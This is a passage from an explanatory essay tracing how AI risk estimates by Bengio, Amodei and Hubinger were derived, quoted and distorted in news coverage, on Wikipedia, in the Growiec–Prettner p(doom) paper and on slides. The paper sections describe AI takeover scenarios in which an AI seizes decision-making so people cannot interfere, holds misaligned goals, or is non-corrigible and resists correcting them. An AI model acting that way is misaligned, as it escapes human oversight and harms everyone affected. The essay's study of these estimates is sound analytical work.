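- **B:** If so, somebody will deliberately give such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- **C:** If so, somebody will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** If A happens, and then B or C, existing defences will protect us.

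The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. If each has a 30% chance, for example, it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. ABC's two inputs look very much like P(A) and this bracketed part, with the last part, the chance that our defences fail, left out. If the bracketed part is 51%, Bengio would get 20% by giving the defences about a 22% chance of working. If it is 80%, he would have to give them a 50% chance, since 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2.

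So the gap shows that readers can't reconstruct Bengio's answer from ABC's account, though ABC did say that there were several inputs. It isn't evidence that he multiplied badly, nor does it prove that he used this formula. ABC reported a chance of human-level AI, while statement A is about a superhuman AI that is also cheap. Bengio also recommended averaging the result over a range of plausible inputs, which can lower it even if defences contribute nothing. Suppose he gave equal weight to two views, one putting ABC's two inputs at 90% and 30%, the other at 10% and 80%. Multiplying the average inputs, 50% and 55%, gives 27.5%, but the products for the two views, 27% and 8%, average only 17.5%.

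Bengio's 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade at least fits what he had written in June. He was 95% confident that superhuman AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, and ten years is twice the lower limit and half the upper one. Before ChatGPT and GPT-4, he had expected it to take 20 to 100 years, which made human-level AI within a decade very unlikely. If he had put that chance at 2% and changed nothing else, his 20% would have been 0.8%. Most of his alarm in 2023 could therefore have come from expecting AI sooner, with no change in how dangerous he thought it was.

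### What the 20% assumes

In all four statements, Bengio assumes that society makes no relevant change to its laws or structure. If he made the same assumption when speaking to ABC, his 20% estimate was conditional on governments carrying on as they are.

Bengio's estimate depends heavily on this condition. He wrote that restricting access to such systems by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost the same factor. The arithmetic works if many people have access and each is equally likely to cause a disaster, independently of the others. A 50% chance that at least one of them does so would then fall to about 0.07%, and a 20% overall risk would fall to about 0.03%. Real users differ, though, and a reckless government might keep its access. Even so, quoting the 20% as a plain forecast leaves out the condition Bengio most wanted people to change.

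His use of "catastrophic" is also broad, covering severe harm to human rights and democracy as well as outcomes in which a large fraction of humanity dies. If Anyone Builds It defines p(doom) more narrowly, as the probability of human extinction "or similarly disastrous outcomes". A permanent dictatorship might meet that definition, but a badly damaged democracy probably wouldn't.

Wikipedia's footnote for Bengio includes the two inputs to his estimate that ABC reported, which is more detail than most entries in the table have, but it doesn't mention regulation. His row used to list an incorrect 50%. That figure matches the chance he gave of human-level AI within a decade, so an editor probably copied an input instead of the final estimate.

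Bengio has objected to being misquoted. In May 2023, a BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he called this "a statement I never made" and explained at greater length what he had been trying to express. ABC's figure is more reliable because it appears in a direct quotation.

He has also talked about the risk without estimating its probability. He told Time in 2023 that nobody could clearly bring the risks to zero, but that if we could cut the probability of bad things "by a factor of 10, well, let's do it." In the FAQ, he argued that even a small probability should be taken seriously when the possible harm is so large. His case for action never depended on a 20% estimate and would hold even at 2%, which may be why he could mention the 20% so casually. In November 2026, Wikipedia's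 row for him was still based on the July 2023 interview.

### Amodei's range

Amodei's figure has changed less than the words around it.

| Date | Where | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Fortune | "Maybe 10% or 20%" | "This will go wrong" |
| October 2023 | *The Logan Bartlett Show* | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" |
| September 2025 | Axios summit | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
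| June 2026 | Bloomberg's *The Circuit* | 10–25% | Civilisational collapse, in a website's summary |

Amodei gave the earliest of these figures when an interviewer asked whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. According to Fortune (2023), he guessed that things would go really well, then mentioned the risk. He also advised people not to "freak out about" existential dangers, which he said would come at the end of AI's exponential growth.

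The better-known range comes from *EP 82* of The Logan Bartlett Show, released on 6 October 2023, which has a chapter of just under three minutes on the "Probability of AI Catastrophe". The Blaze quoted Amodei as saying that his chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" might be "somewhere between" 10% and 25%. IBTimes UK reported that he wanted to count failures of the model itself alongside "people or organisations or nation states misusing the model", or the model causing conflict among them. His range would therefore include a war that AI helped to start and that wrecked civilisation, even if billions of people survived.

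The press made the event Amodei described narrower and more frightening. IBTimes UK wrote that he put the chance of AI "destroying the world" as high as 25%, and The Blaze turned this into a one in four chance of destroying humanity. The campaign group Control AI complained about companies that thought their products might "kill you all". The podcast's chapter list has a separate chapter called "Will AI destroy humanity?", nearly 40 minutes before the chapter on catastrophe.

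Amodei added that his range left a 75–90% chance "that this technology is developed and everything goes fine". The two ranges add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future in which nobody develops the technology. He was probably taking its development for granted, which would make 10–25% a conditional estimate. The distinction matters because he put the chance that AI progress stalls at "maybe 20 or 25%" in a July 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post. If a stall removed the danger completely, a 25% risk given continued progress would be 19–20% overall.

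Amodei also left out the possibility that AI makes life worse without causing a catastrophe. Either he thinks that outcome is nearly impossible, or he was using "catastrophically wrong" loosely to mean any outcome that isn't fine.

### "I really hate that term"

On stage in Washington on 17 September 2025, Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, asked Amodei for his p(doom). Amodei replied, "I really hate that term", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). But he then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

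Reporters disagreed about what the bad outcome was. Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI "destroys humanity". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called it a "society-ending disaster". Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* mentions job losses and security risks in its headline but later calls the same figure a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all". Amodei almost certainly didn't mean job losses, because he discussed them separately in the same conversation, where he suspected that the government would have to support people through the disruption.

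Axios also reported that Amodei had given 25% before, but his earlier estimate was a range of 10–25%. Readers who relied on Axios would therefore think his estimate hadn't changed since 2023, even though the move from that range to 25% might suggest he had become more worried.

Amodei's 2026 statements suggest that his view hadn't changed. In January he published a 38-page essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which warned of a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage unless people act quickly and wisely, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He was more guarded about probabilities in the essay than he had been on stage, writing that "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He also rejected claims that disaster is inevitable or will happen "by default", in a passage that Lockwood reproduces in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*.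 In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz mostly agreed about the uncertainty, but complained that Amodei wrote about "autonomy" when he could have said "AI takeover" or "everyone dies". Blunter language would also have made it clearer which outcomes Amodei meant.

In June Amodei talked to Emily Chang for Bloomberg's *The Circuit*. A summary published with the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), reports that he reaffirmed a 10–25% chance of "civilizational collapse" and argued that Anthropic lowers the risk more than it raises it. The word "collapse" may be Chang's or that of whoever wrote the summary. The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture* attributes to him a remark that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing, followed by "That's right. 25% is too high." People don't usually answer themselves with "That's right", so Chang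 probably made the plane comparison. "25% is too high" sounds like Amodei, and it makes sense only if he accepts the number as roughly his own.

Amodei also complained about how his numbers are quoted, though he was talking about his forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He told Chang that people always cut the clips to three seconds, when his real point was that he didn't know what would happen and was giving "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be". In the documentary version, *Inside Anthropic* (2026), he says he has written about these things much more carefully and that his message is "definitely not 'doom is coming'". If he means his p(doom) the same way, 10–25% is only a rough estimate of the risk.

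### The row that joins 2023 to 2025

Wikipedia lists Amodei at "10–25%" and dates the figure 17 September 2025, the day of the Axios summit. He said 25% that day, and the range is from October 2023. The row's only reference is the Axios report, which supports the 25% but doesn't mention 10%. He apparently reaffirmed the range in June 2026, so the row is now about right, though it doesn't cite that statement.

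The more serious problem is that Amodei's figure appears in a table with estimates of different outcomes. The founder of 15.ai, three rows above him, gives "<1%" for human extinction by 2100. Amodei's row has no footnote, so he looks at least ten times as worried about the same thing. Nobody knows how much of his 25% is for extinction. In Christiano's breakdown, most humans die in about 43% of the bad futures. If the same share applied to Amodei's 25%, the chance of most humans dying would be about 11%, and extinction would be less likely still.

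Axios published both versions of Amodei's figure on 9 September 2026. Scribner gave 10–25% for "a catastrophic outcome". The article on the extinction debate gave 25% for things going "really, really badly", just after Hinton's estimate for human extinction. Quoting Amodei's vague phrase was the best a reporter could do, but readers who have just seen the word "extinction" will probably take his 25% as an estimate of that too.

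### What the sum and the repetition add

Amodei has repeated the range, so he is unlikely to have misspoken or been caught off guard. He had years to withdraw it and seems to have stood by it, so a writer can fairly attribute it to him as a current view. The repetition is weaker evidence that he keeps re-examining the question. In the June interview he said that AI was "getting to be a bigger and bigger risk", and also that he was "increasingly optimistic" about getting through it. These two changes may have cancelled out, but the range is so wide that his estimate could have doubled from 12% to 24% and stayed within it.

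Bengio's figure is older, but readers can update it by changing its inputs, as they can with Carlsmith's six steps. For example, raising his 50% chance of human-level AI by 2033 to 90%, with the other inputs unchanged, raises the total from 20% to 36%. Amodei's range has no such inputs, so people who disagree over whether he should say 10% or 25% can't trace their disagreement to a particular assumption in his estimate.

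Neither man set a deadline for the catastrophe. Bengio's decade covers only the building of the AI, so a disaster in 2045 could count if the system that caused it was built in 2032, but not if it was built in 2034. Amodei has given no period, so his 25% could refer to the next ten years or the next hundred, and Anthropic would need very different plans for each.

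## Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" of September 2026

Evan Hubinger gave his figure in one sentence of a roughly fifty-word post on X, which anyone could read in full and copy exactly. Bengio and Amodei gave theirs aloud, so checking them requires a recording or a careful reporter's account.

### Two posts on a Tuesday evening

The quote chain began on X at 5:04 p.m. San Francisco time on 8 September 2026, according to the timestamp encoded in the post's ID, when Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), an article on the local news site SFist, reproduces his announcement and quotes from the rest of the thread. Coxon accused both companies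 of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no percentage.

He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. If he is right, some of the p(doom) estimates that people at AI companies give publicly may be lower than their real ones.

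Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after Coxon's first post. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His next sentence was "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem.

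He later added a clarification, which Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* quotes in full. He thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.

Hubinger defined the event and the period more precisely than most p(doom) figures do. His figure is the probability that all humans die by September 2036. He used "we" when saying that AI could kill everyone but "I" when giving the number, so the estimate is his own and not his colleagues'. He gave no upper limit, so ">10%" is consistent with an estimate of 11% or 60%.

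However, the two men used different periods. Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away, while Hubinger's "next decade" is ten years long. Coxon gave no odds, so by agreeing with him Hubinger accepted only that AI could kill everyone by about 2030. Hubinger's ">10%" covers the longer period, but someone reading the two posts together could easily apply it to the shorter one.

### What reporters kept

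The Independent put Christiano's 50% in a headline nine days after the podcast's general release. Ali (2026) summarised Hubinger's post on Substack within three hours, keeping both "greater than 10%" and the decade it applied to. The next day Newsnight asked Hinton about the figure.

Much of the early coverage was accurate. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives the lower bound in its headline and the time period in its first sentence, followed by Hubinger's own words. It dates the post to Wednesday, which was correct in London, where it was 2:27 a.m. when he posted it. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* includes both the bound and the period in its headline, so lack of space doesn't justify omitting either.

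Chinese and Turkish news reports also kept the lower bound. 界面's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* (2026) includes "over 10%" and the ten-year period in its headline, and makes clear that this was Hubinger's personal view. The broadcaster TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla* keeps "more than 10%".

Most of these reports also kept the event the figure referred to. Reporters could reinterpret Christiano's "doom" because he hadn't defined it on the podcast, but the phrase "all humans" left little room for that.

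### What changed

Maxwell's headline has "10% Chance", without "more than". The headline of Xataka's Spanish article, *Están jugando con nuestras vidas*, also leaves out "more than". This turns a minimum into an estimate. If Hubinger's best guess were 30%, readers of those headlines would think it was 10%. Both articles give the figure as a lower bound further down.

| Report | Figure in the headline | Low risk from present models | Hubinger's job |
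|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | More than 10% | Left out | Alignment Science Lead |
| Tom's Hardware | More than 10% | Left out | Safety researcher, and also "security researcher" |
| TRT Haber | More than 10% | Left out | Works on AI's fit with human values |
| Maxwell | 10% | Kept | Alignment Science Lead |
| Xataka | 10% | Kept | Directs Anthropic's alignment strategy |
| Hindustan Times | None | Kept | Alignment Science Lead |

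The three outlets with the most accurate headlines left out Hubinger's remark about present models, while the two that dropped "more than" included it. The remark wasn't in the original post, so reporters could copy the post perfectly and still miss it, and the earliest ones couldn't have included it. Without it, a reader might think Hubinger expected today's chatbots to kill everyone. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’* and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* also included the remark. The Financial Express article was unusually careful to explain that Anthropic itself had not put a 10% probability on extinction.

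The differences in job title are mostly harmless. Ali called Hubinger "Head of Alignment Stress-Testing". According to Exame's *Ele foi contratado para achar falhas no Claude* (2026), a Brazilian profile, he created that team in 2024 to try to show that Anthropic's own safety techniques fail. "Security researcher" is more misleading, since it usually means someone who looks for weaknesses in computer systems. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* calls Coxon and Hubinger "a pair of engineers", which obscures that one of them studies this danger for a living.

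Some writers added conditions. Maxwell's opening sentence limits the 10% to a future "without proper safeguards". Hubinger had written that Anthropic lacked a plan, which sounds like part of his reason for worrying, not a condition on the number. Exame reported that Anthropic's researchers, in the plural, put the chance at more than 10% if AI develops into a superintelligence.

That "if" changes the number's meaning. If superintelligence is the only danger and has a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, a 10% risk given superintelligence is a 5% risk overall. Hubinger gave the overall figure, so it should already include his doubts about whether superintelligence will arrive in time.

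Some reports confused Coxon's time period with Hubinger's. Hindustan Times stretched Coxon's "end of the decade" to "within the next decade", and TRT Haber made it ten years. In her Not-Ship newsletter of 16 September, Shendruk quoted Hubinger's sentence correctly and called it a "one in ten chance", but then shortened his period by restating the claim as a greater than 10% chance that AI destroys us "by 2030". That date probably comes from Coxon.

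The end of 2030 was about 4.3 years away when Hubinger posted. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over ten years would come to

1 − 0.9^0.43 ≈ 4.4%

by then. In the other direction, a 10% risk by the end of 2030 would come to about 22% over the full ten years. Shendruk was arguing that such numbers are meaningless, but her version made Hubinger sound more than twice as alarmed as he had said he was.

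Other headlines left out the number. 650 KENI's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) replaces both the probability and the decade with "Soon", although the page's description gives both. The radio station tagged the page "ai-assisted", so a language model may have contributed to the wording. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* goes on to describe the companies as "knowing" that "AI could kill all humans within next decade". The second quotation joins the end of one of Hubinger's sentences to the end of the next, omitting the percentage between them.

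Newport's title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presented one employee's estimate as a threat by his employer. Newport quoted the post underneath, so anyone who read on could see that Hubinger hadn't threatened anyone.

Most of these writers had Hubinger's exact words in front of them, and none misheard him. They introduced errors when summarising what they had just quoted or were about to quote. Financial Express put quotation marks around a paraphrase one paragraph before printing the real sentence. Because the quote was usually there too, readers could often catch the mistake without leaving the page. Readers of the Independent in 2023 could not check Christiano's 50% this way.

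### Wikipedia's row

Wikipedia's row for Hubinger has ">10%", and a footnote explains that this is the probability of human extinction "within the next decade" from 2026. Adding the year is useful because someone who copied Hubinger's sentence in 2029 without its date would seem to be quoting a forecast for 2039.

The row is dated 8 September, the date in San Francisco when the post went up, although the CNBC article it cites came out on the 9th. Editors got the date right, but they cited a news report when they could have linked directly to the statement.

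### Should he have given a number at all?

On 13 September the computer engineer Bryan Cantrill published an essay, *The contagion of fear*, accusing Coxon and Hubinger of spreading fear irresponsibly. Cantrill (2026) admits that in his first year at university he and some friends told a room full of humanities students that a virus was spreading through their computers. The students panicked, switched off their machines and lost work in the week before finals. When he and his friends explained that they had made it up, some of the students didn't believe them.

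Cantrill argues that the public can't check most technical claims and has to trust specialists, who should therefore be most careful when they raise an alarm. He thinks fear spreads faster than any evidence that follows, and that the number of frightened experts then starts to look like evidence. He also disputes the claim on engineering grounds, arguing that killing everyone would require action in the physical world, where people build and control the machinery, and that intelligence alone doesn't provide that. He notes that Coxon mentioned bioweapons and hacked infrastructure without being an expert on either.

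The prank is an imperfect comparison, because Cantrill knew there was no virus, while he accepts that Coxon is probably afraid himself. The charge is therefore recklessness, not dishonesty. His account of how alarm spreads fits this case better, and it even fits his own essay, which credits the ">10%" to Coxon first and has Hubinger agreeing with it. The number came only from Hubinger, but in Cantrill's version two insiders appear to have vouched for it.

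Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* presents Hinton as another supporter of the number in much the same way. It reports that he told Newsnight an estimate of "greater than 10 per cent" was not unreasonable, but the estimate he was describing was 10%. The magazine complains that journalists asked remarkably little about where the claims came from.

Jake Gold, who builds computing infrastructure for AI, agreed with Cantrill the next day but focused his criticism on the percentage. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that a stated probability implies expertise, so most people who hear "10%" from an "alignment science lead" will assume it is an expert estimate. Yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. During the COVID pandemic, he writes, epidemiologists at least had earlier outbreaks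 and known biological mechanisms to work from. He adds that Hubinger only graduated in 2019.

Exame reports the same graduation date and says that Hubinger then, among other things, did a research internship at OpenAI with Christiano and co-wrote a paper on how a model might develop goals its makers never intended. He therefore knows a good deal about one step toward a catastrophe. A forecast of extinction also depends on biology, infrastructure and how governments would respond, and Gold is right that alignment research doesn't qualify anyone to judge those. Christiano had said something similar about his own figures.

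Gold also argues that a probability implies evidence. He accepts that technical people can use such numbers to compare and update their beliefs. But he thinks the public will mistake a subjective estimate for a measurement, so researchers should explain the danger in words. Hubinger tried to prevent that mistake by writing "I personally think", and most outlets that quoted him kept the phrase. His post also has the defined outcome and deadline that Tim Harford looks for in a forecast, although even if everyone is alive in 2036, that would not prove it wrong.

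Coxon's warning, which had no number, shows how Gold's advice works in practice. It was at least as frightening as Hubinger's and had a shorter deadline, but readers couldn't tell whether "could kill us all" meant a 50% chance or a 0.1% chance. Leaving out the number avoids false precision, but it also removes the one part of the claim that a critic could call too high.

By then many other insiders had joined in. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic announcing whether their estimates were under 10%, over 10% or above 50%, and argues that nobody has a framework for assigning such odds. It also quotes Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who disagreed with Coxon without giving a percentage. He thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but found Coxon's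 account of the two companies plausible and disconcerting.

Samuel Marks, one of Hubinger's colleagues at Anthropic, defended the warnings as sincere, saying that developers, especially the more experienced ones, were genuinely worried about a disaster, according to Xataka. The article also treats Coxon's decision to give up his financial stake in Anthropic as evidence that he meant what he wrote, though it notes that this doesn't make him right. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who suspects a marketing stunt, but not to Gold, who never doubted that Hubinger believed his number.

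## Reuse in papers, slide decks and language models

Once a figure is in a public table, writers can use it without going back to the person who gave it. Scribner's explainer for Axios links to PauseAI's list, and the figures in Shendruk's newsletter match Wikipedia's. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes estimates for eight named people and one group of forecasters, taken from PauseAI, alongside a model of how AI might end in catastrophe. Growiec lists the paper as a 2026 article in the journal *Economic Modelling*, so writers can now cite a journal for these numbers instead of a campaign group.

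### One figure, four probabilities

The model concerns transformative AI, which Growiec and Prettner define as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. They divide p(doom) into four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. **p₁:** Transformative AI arrives within a set period.
2. **p₂:** It takes over, meaning that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
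3. **p₃:** Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
4. **p₄:** Its goals are good at first, but it is "non-corrigible", so it doesn't correct them when they later turn out to be harmful.

Doom means human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and there are two routes to it. The AI can have bad goals from the start, or it can have good ones that go wrong later. Adding the two routes gives

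p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄].

Growiec and Prettner don't treat an AI takeover as bad in itself. If the AI has good goals and can correct them, the result is what they call "cornucopia", in which the economy grows at perhaps 20–30% a year and people benefit. Christiano, by contrast, counted his entire 22% probability of AI takeover as a ruined future.

To match a person to the model, Growiec and Prettner chose four values that give roughly the figure on PauseAI's list. Hinton's listed figure is 50%, and his values are 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6:

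0.7 × 0.9 × [0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6] ≈ 0.48.

Hinton didn't supply any of these values. Growiec and Prettner write that, to their knowledge, nobody has asked experts for the four probabilities. In a note under the table, they add that the values are only illustrations and that readers should not attribute them to the people named. The warning is necessary because a single p(doom) can't determine the four probabilities. Growiec and Prettner point out that several quite different outlooks lead to a p(doom) of about 20%. The last two columns below show how much these outlooks differ.

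| Person named | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Doom | Cornucopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 6% |
| Dario Amodei | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 65% |

The cornucopia column is p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄). The three rows have similar chances of doom, but the values beside Musk's name make an AI paradise about ten times as likely as the values beside Bengio's do. If Musk's real reasons for saying 10–20% were closer to "I have no idea", the first row would represent his view better.

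Bengio's row is titled "Radically Agnostic" and sets every probability at one half. But he had published a method for working out his own figure that included the chance of somebody deliberately giving a powerful AI a catastrophic goal. Growiec and Prettner leave out deliberate misuse and accidents, and say the total risk is therefore higher than in their analysis. That omission makes some of the matches doubtful. Amodei said his 10–25% included people and countries misusing AI, so only part of it belongs in a formula that covers only the danger from AI takeover.

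### What changed on the way into the paper

The paper's 50% figure for Hinton probably comes from the "kinda 50-50" in PauseAI's note. That phrase was about good outcomes, but the paper gives 50% as the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. It doesn't include his usual public figure of 10–20%.

Growiec and Prettner's table lists LeCun at "< 0.01%", but their text describes his view as "a confident 0%". His original remark was a comparison with an asteroid and included no number. They also write that Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned figures of about 10–25%, but Altman has no row in their table, and Wikipedia's entry for him is ">0%".

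Growiec and Prettner also attach a time frame to the figures. Near the end of the paper, they write that experts and technology leaders have repeatedly given estimates above 10% "for the next 25-75 years", and refer readers to the table. Most of the people in the table gave no period. Amodei, for example, expressed an open-ended worry, which the phrase turns into a forecast.

Even a careful writer who copies a row from PauseAI's list gets only a name and a percentage, and has to supply any other details. Readers who follow Growiec and Prettner's link may not find the same numbers, because PauseAI changes the list without dating the entries. Growiec and Prettner give access dates for some other web pages but not for this one.

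The paper's first version, from March 2025, cited an average estimate of 9% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from the forecasting site Metaculus, with AI responsible for about 8 points. A version from April 2026 updates those figures to 5% and 3 points but keeps the same sentence giving LeCun 0%, Hinton and Christiano about 50%, and Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy almost 100%. Metaculus shows when its forecast has changed, whereas an undated list gives an author no reason to check whether Hinton has changed his mind.

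### What the results depend on

Growiec and Prettner write that, given the uncertainty about the true p(doom), they "refrain from any positive predictions". In economics, a positive claim is about what is or will be, and a normative one is about what people should do. Growiec and Prettner ask the normative questions of how much risk society should accept in return for faster growth and how much it should pay to remove that risk.

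To answer the first, they imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and compares two futures. In one, AI never takes over and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over, and either everyone dies immediately or cornucopia begins. If W₀ is the value of the first future and W is the value of cornucopia, the planner is indifferent when (1 − p₃) × W = W₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

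p₃ = 1 − W₀/W.

This calculation uses no figure from PauseAI. The answer depends mainly on θ (theta), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The planner gets (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ) units of wellbeing from consumption C. When θ is 1.5, wellbeing cannot exceed 2, however rich people become. When θ is 1 or less, wellbeing has no ceiling, so explosive growth can justify a very large risk.

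With growth of 30% a year after a takeover, and a planner who discounts the future by 3% a year, the results are:

| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic because most studies of individual behaviour find values above 1. They also warn that people's attitudes to their own consumption may not be a guide to how humanity should treat the risk of extinction, and they urge caution in interpreting the results.

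The answer also depends on how far people today are above subsistence, the level of consumption below which they would die. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which looks more like an annual amount in dollars than a realistic ratio. At that ratio, people already have more than 99% of the wellbeing they could ever have when θ is 1.5, so the planner has almost nothing to gain from cornucopia. Repeating the calculation with a ratio of 100 raises the acceptable risk from the published 0.28% to about 6%, which is still below most of the figures in the table.

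The borrowed figures come back when Growiec and Prettner turn to the second question, how much to pay. They write that even for LeCun's low estimate, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk. The calculation uses p₃ = p₄ = 0.01, as in LeCun's row, but it starts from the moment of an AI takeover. The chance of doom from then on is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 2%.

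This is about 200 times the 0.01% beside his name. Doom is so unlikely in his row mainly because a takeover is unlikely, with p₁ at 0.5 and p₂ at 0.01. "Even LeCun" is not a fair description of what society should pay once a takeover is certain, though the question itself is reasonable. The same method gives the same price for Musk and the superforecasters, because p₃ and p₄ are both 0.1 in each row, although their listed p(doom) figures are 10–20% and 0.38%.

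The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture at the University of Tasmania, cites Growiec and Prettner for the conclusion that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify large spending on safety. It keeps the important qualification that the planner would prefer not to build transformative AI "in some parameterisations". The doubtful figures for individuals played no part in the conclusion.

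The lecture is less accurate about Toby Ord's estimate. It defines extinction as the complete loss of our species, with no survivors, and then gives Ord's odds of "such a catastrophe" as one in six over the coming century. Ord was estimating existential catastrophe from all causes, which includes some catastrophes that would leave survivors. Growiec and Prettner also substitute extinction for existential catastrophe when they cite him for a one in six chance of human extinction by 2100.

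### The same figures on a slide

In February 2026 Growiec presented this work at a seminar on AI safety. One slide in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2026) lists "Subjective p(doom) Guesstimates" for twelve people in two groups. The slide gives no dates, sources or definitions of doom.

The slide's title is a hedge, and a speaker can explain more aloud, but anyone who opens the file later has only the slide. It rounds LeCun to about 0% and puts Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy together at about 100%. It lists Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, at about 80%, although the paper has him at 70%. His figure may differ only because putting him on the same line as Hendrycks saves space.

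The second group, under the heading "AI labs do not deny this", puts Altman, Amodei and Musk together at 10–25%, which is Amodei's range. Musk's row in the paper lists 10–20%, and Altman seems to have been given a range because he runs a similar company. The group also includes Shane Legg's 2011 range of 5–50%.

A much more widely seen slide appeared in *The AI Dilemma*, a 2023 talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful technology. They told their audience that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. The claim goes back to a 2022 AI Impacts survey with 738 respondents.

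Two of the survey's questions could seem to support the slide. In one, researchers divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, and 48% of them gave at least 10% to "extremely bad". In the other, researchers estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 10%. The slide's reference to control matches the second question, but it leaves out disempowerment.

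The phrase "half of AI researchers" leaves out how uncertain the figure is. Fewer than a quarter of the 738 respondents answered that question, because AI Impacts asked different people different questions. With so few answers, chance alone could shift the figure by at least seven percentage points in either direction, even if the respondents were typical of the field. Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited didn't reply, and nobody knows whether those who did were more worried than the rest.

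The 48% comes from a differently worded question and is close to half, so the result behind the slide doesn't seem to be a fluke of one small group. But a median of 10% also means that at least half of the respondents gave 10% or less. Harris and Raskin could have presented the same data that way, and their audience would have got a different impression.

### Sorting people without numbers

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups experts' views by what they expect to happen. In the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds a superintelligence can overpower everyone else. In the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and is likely to die out or be permanently disempowered. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of people's work without ending civilisation or overturning the balance of military power.

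A column of percentages can hide similarities between people's views. Amadori and colleagues cite both Hendrycks's and Amodei's writings when they set out the dominance doctrine, because both men have discussed how a lead in AI could become a lasting advantage over rival countries. Growiec and Prettner's table lists Hendrycks at more than 80% and Amodei at 10–25%, which makes them look like opponents, but two people can agree about what is at stake in a race and still disagree about whether the winner would stay in control.

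Many footnotes also quote the sentence they rely on. For Bengio, this is his estimate of when superhuman AI will arrive, so readers can see what he was estimating without opening the link. But the paper uses weaker sources in places, such as Wikipedia for the idea of recursive self-improvement.

Categories also have drawbacks. "Likely" could mean 55% or 99%, and someone who thinks extinction has a one in five chance doesn't fit neatly into any of them. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge across the three doctrines. A probability is a convenient way to express such divided opinion, provided it comes with a definition.

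### Asking 241 language models

Published figures may also have entered the training data of language models. In November 2026 Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 models from 33 developers a survey question about AI risk. He reports the results in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

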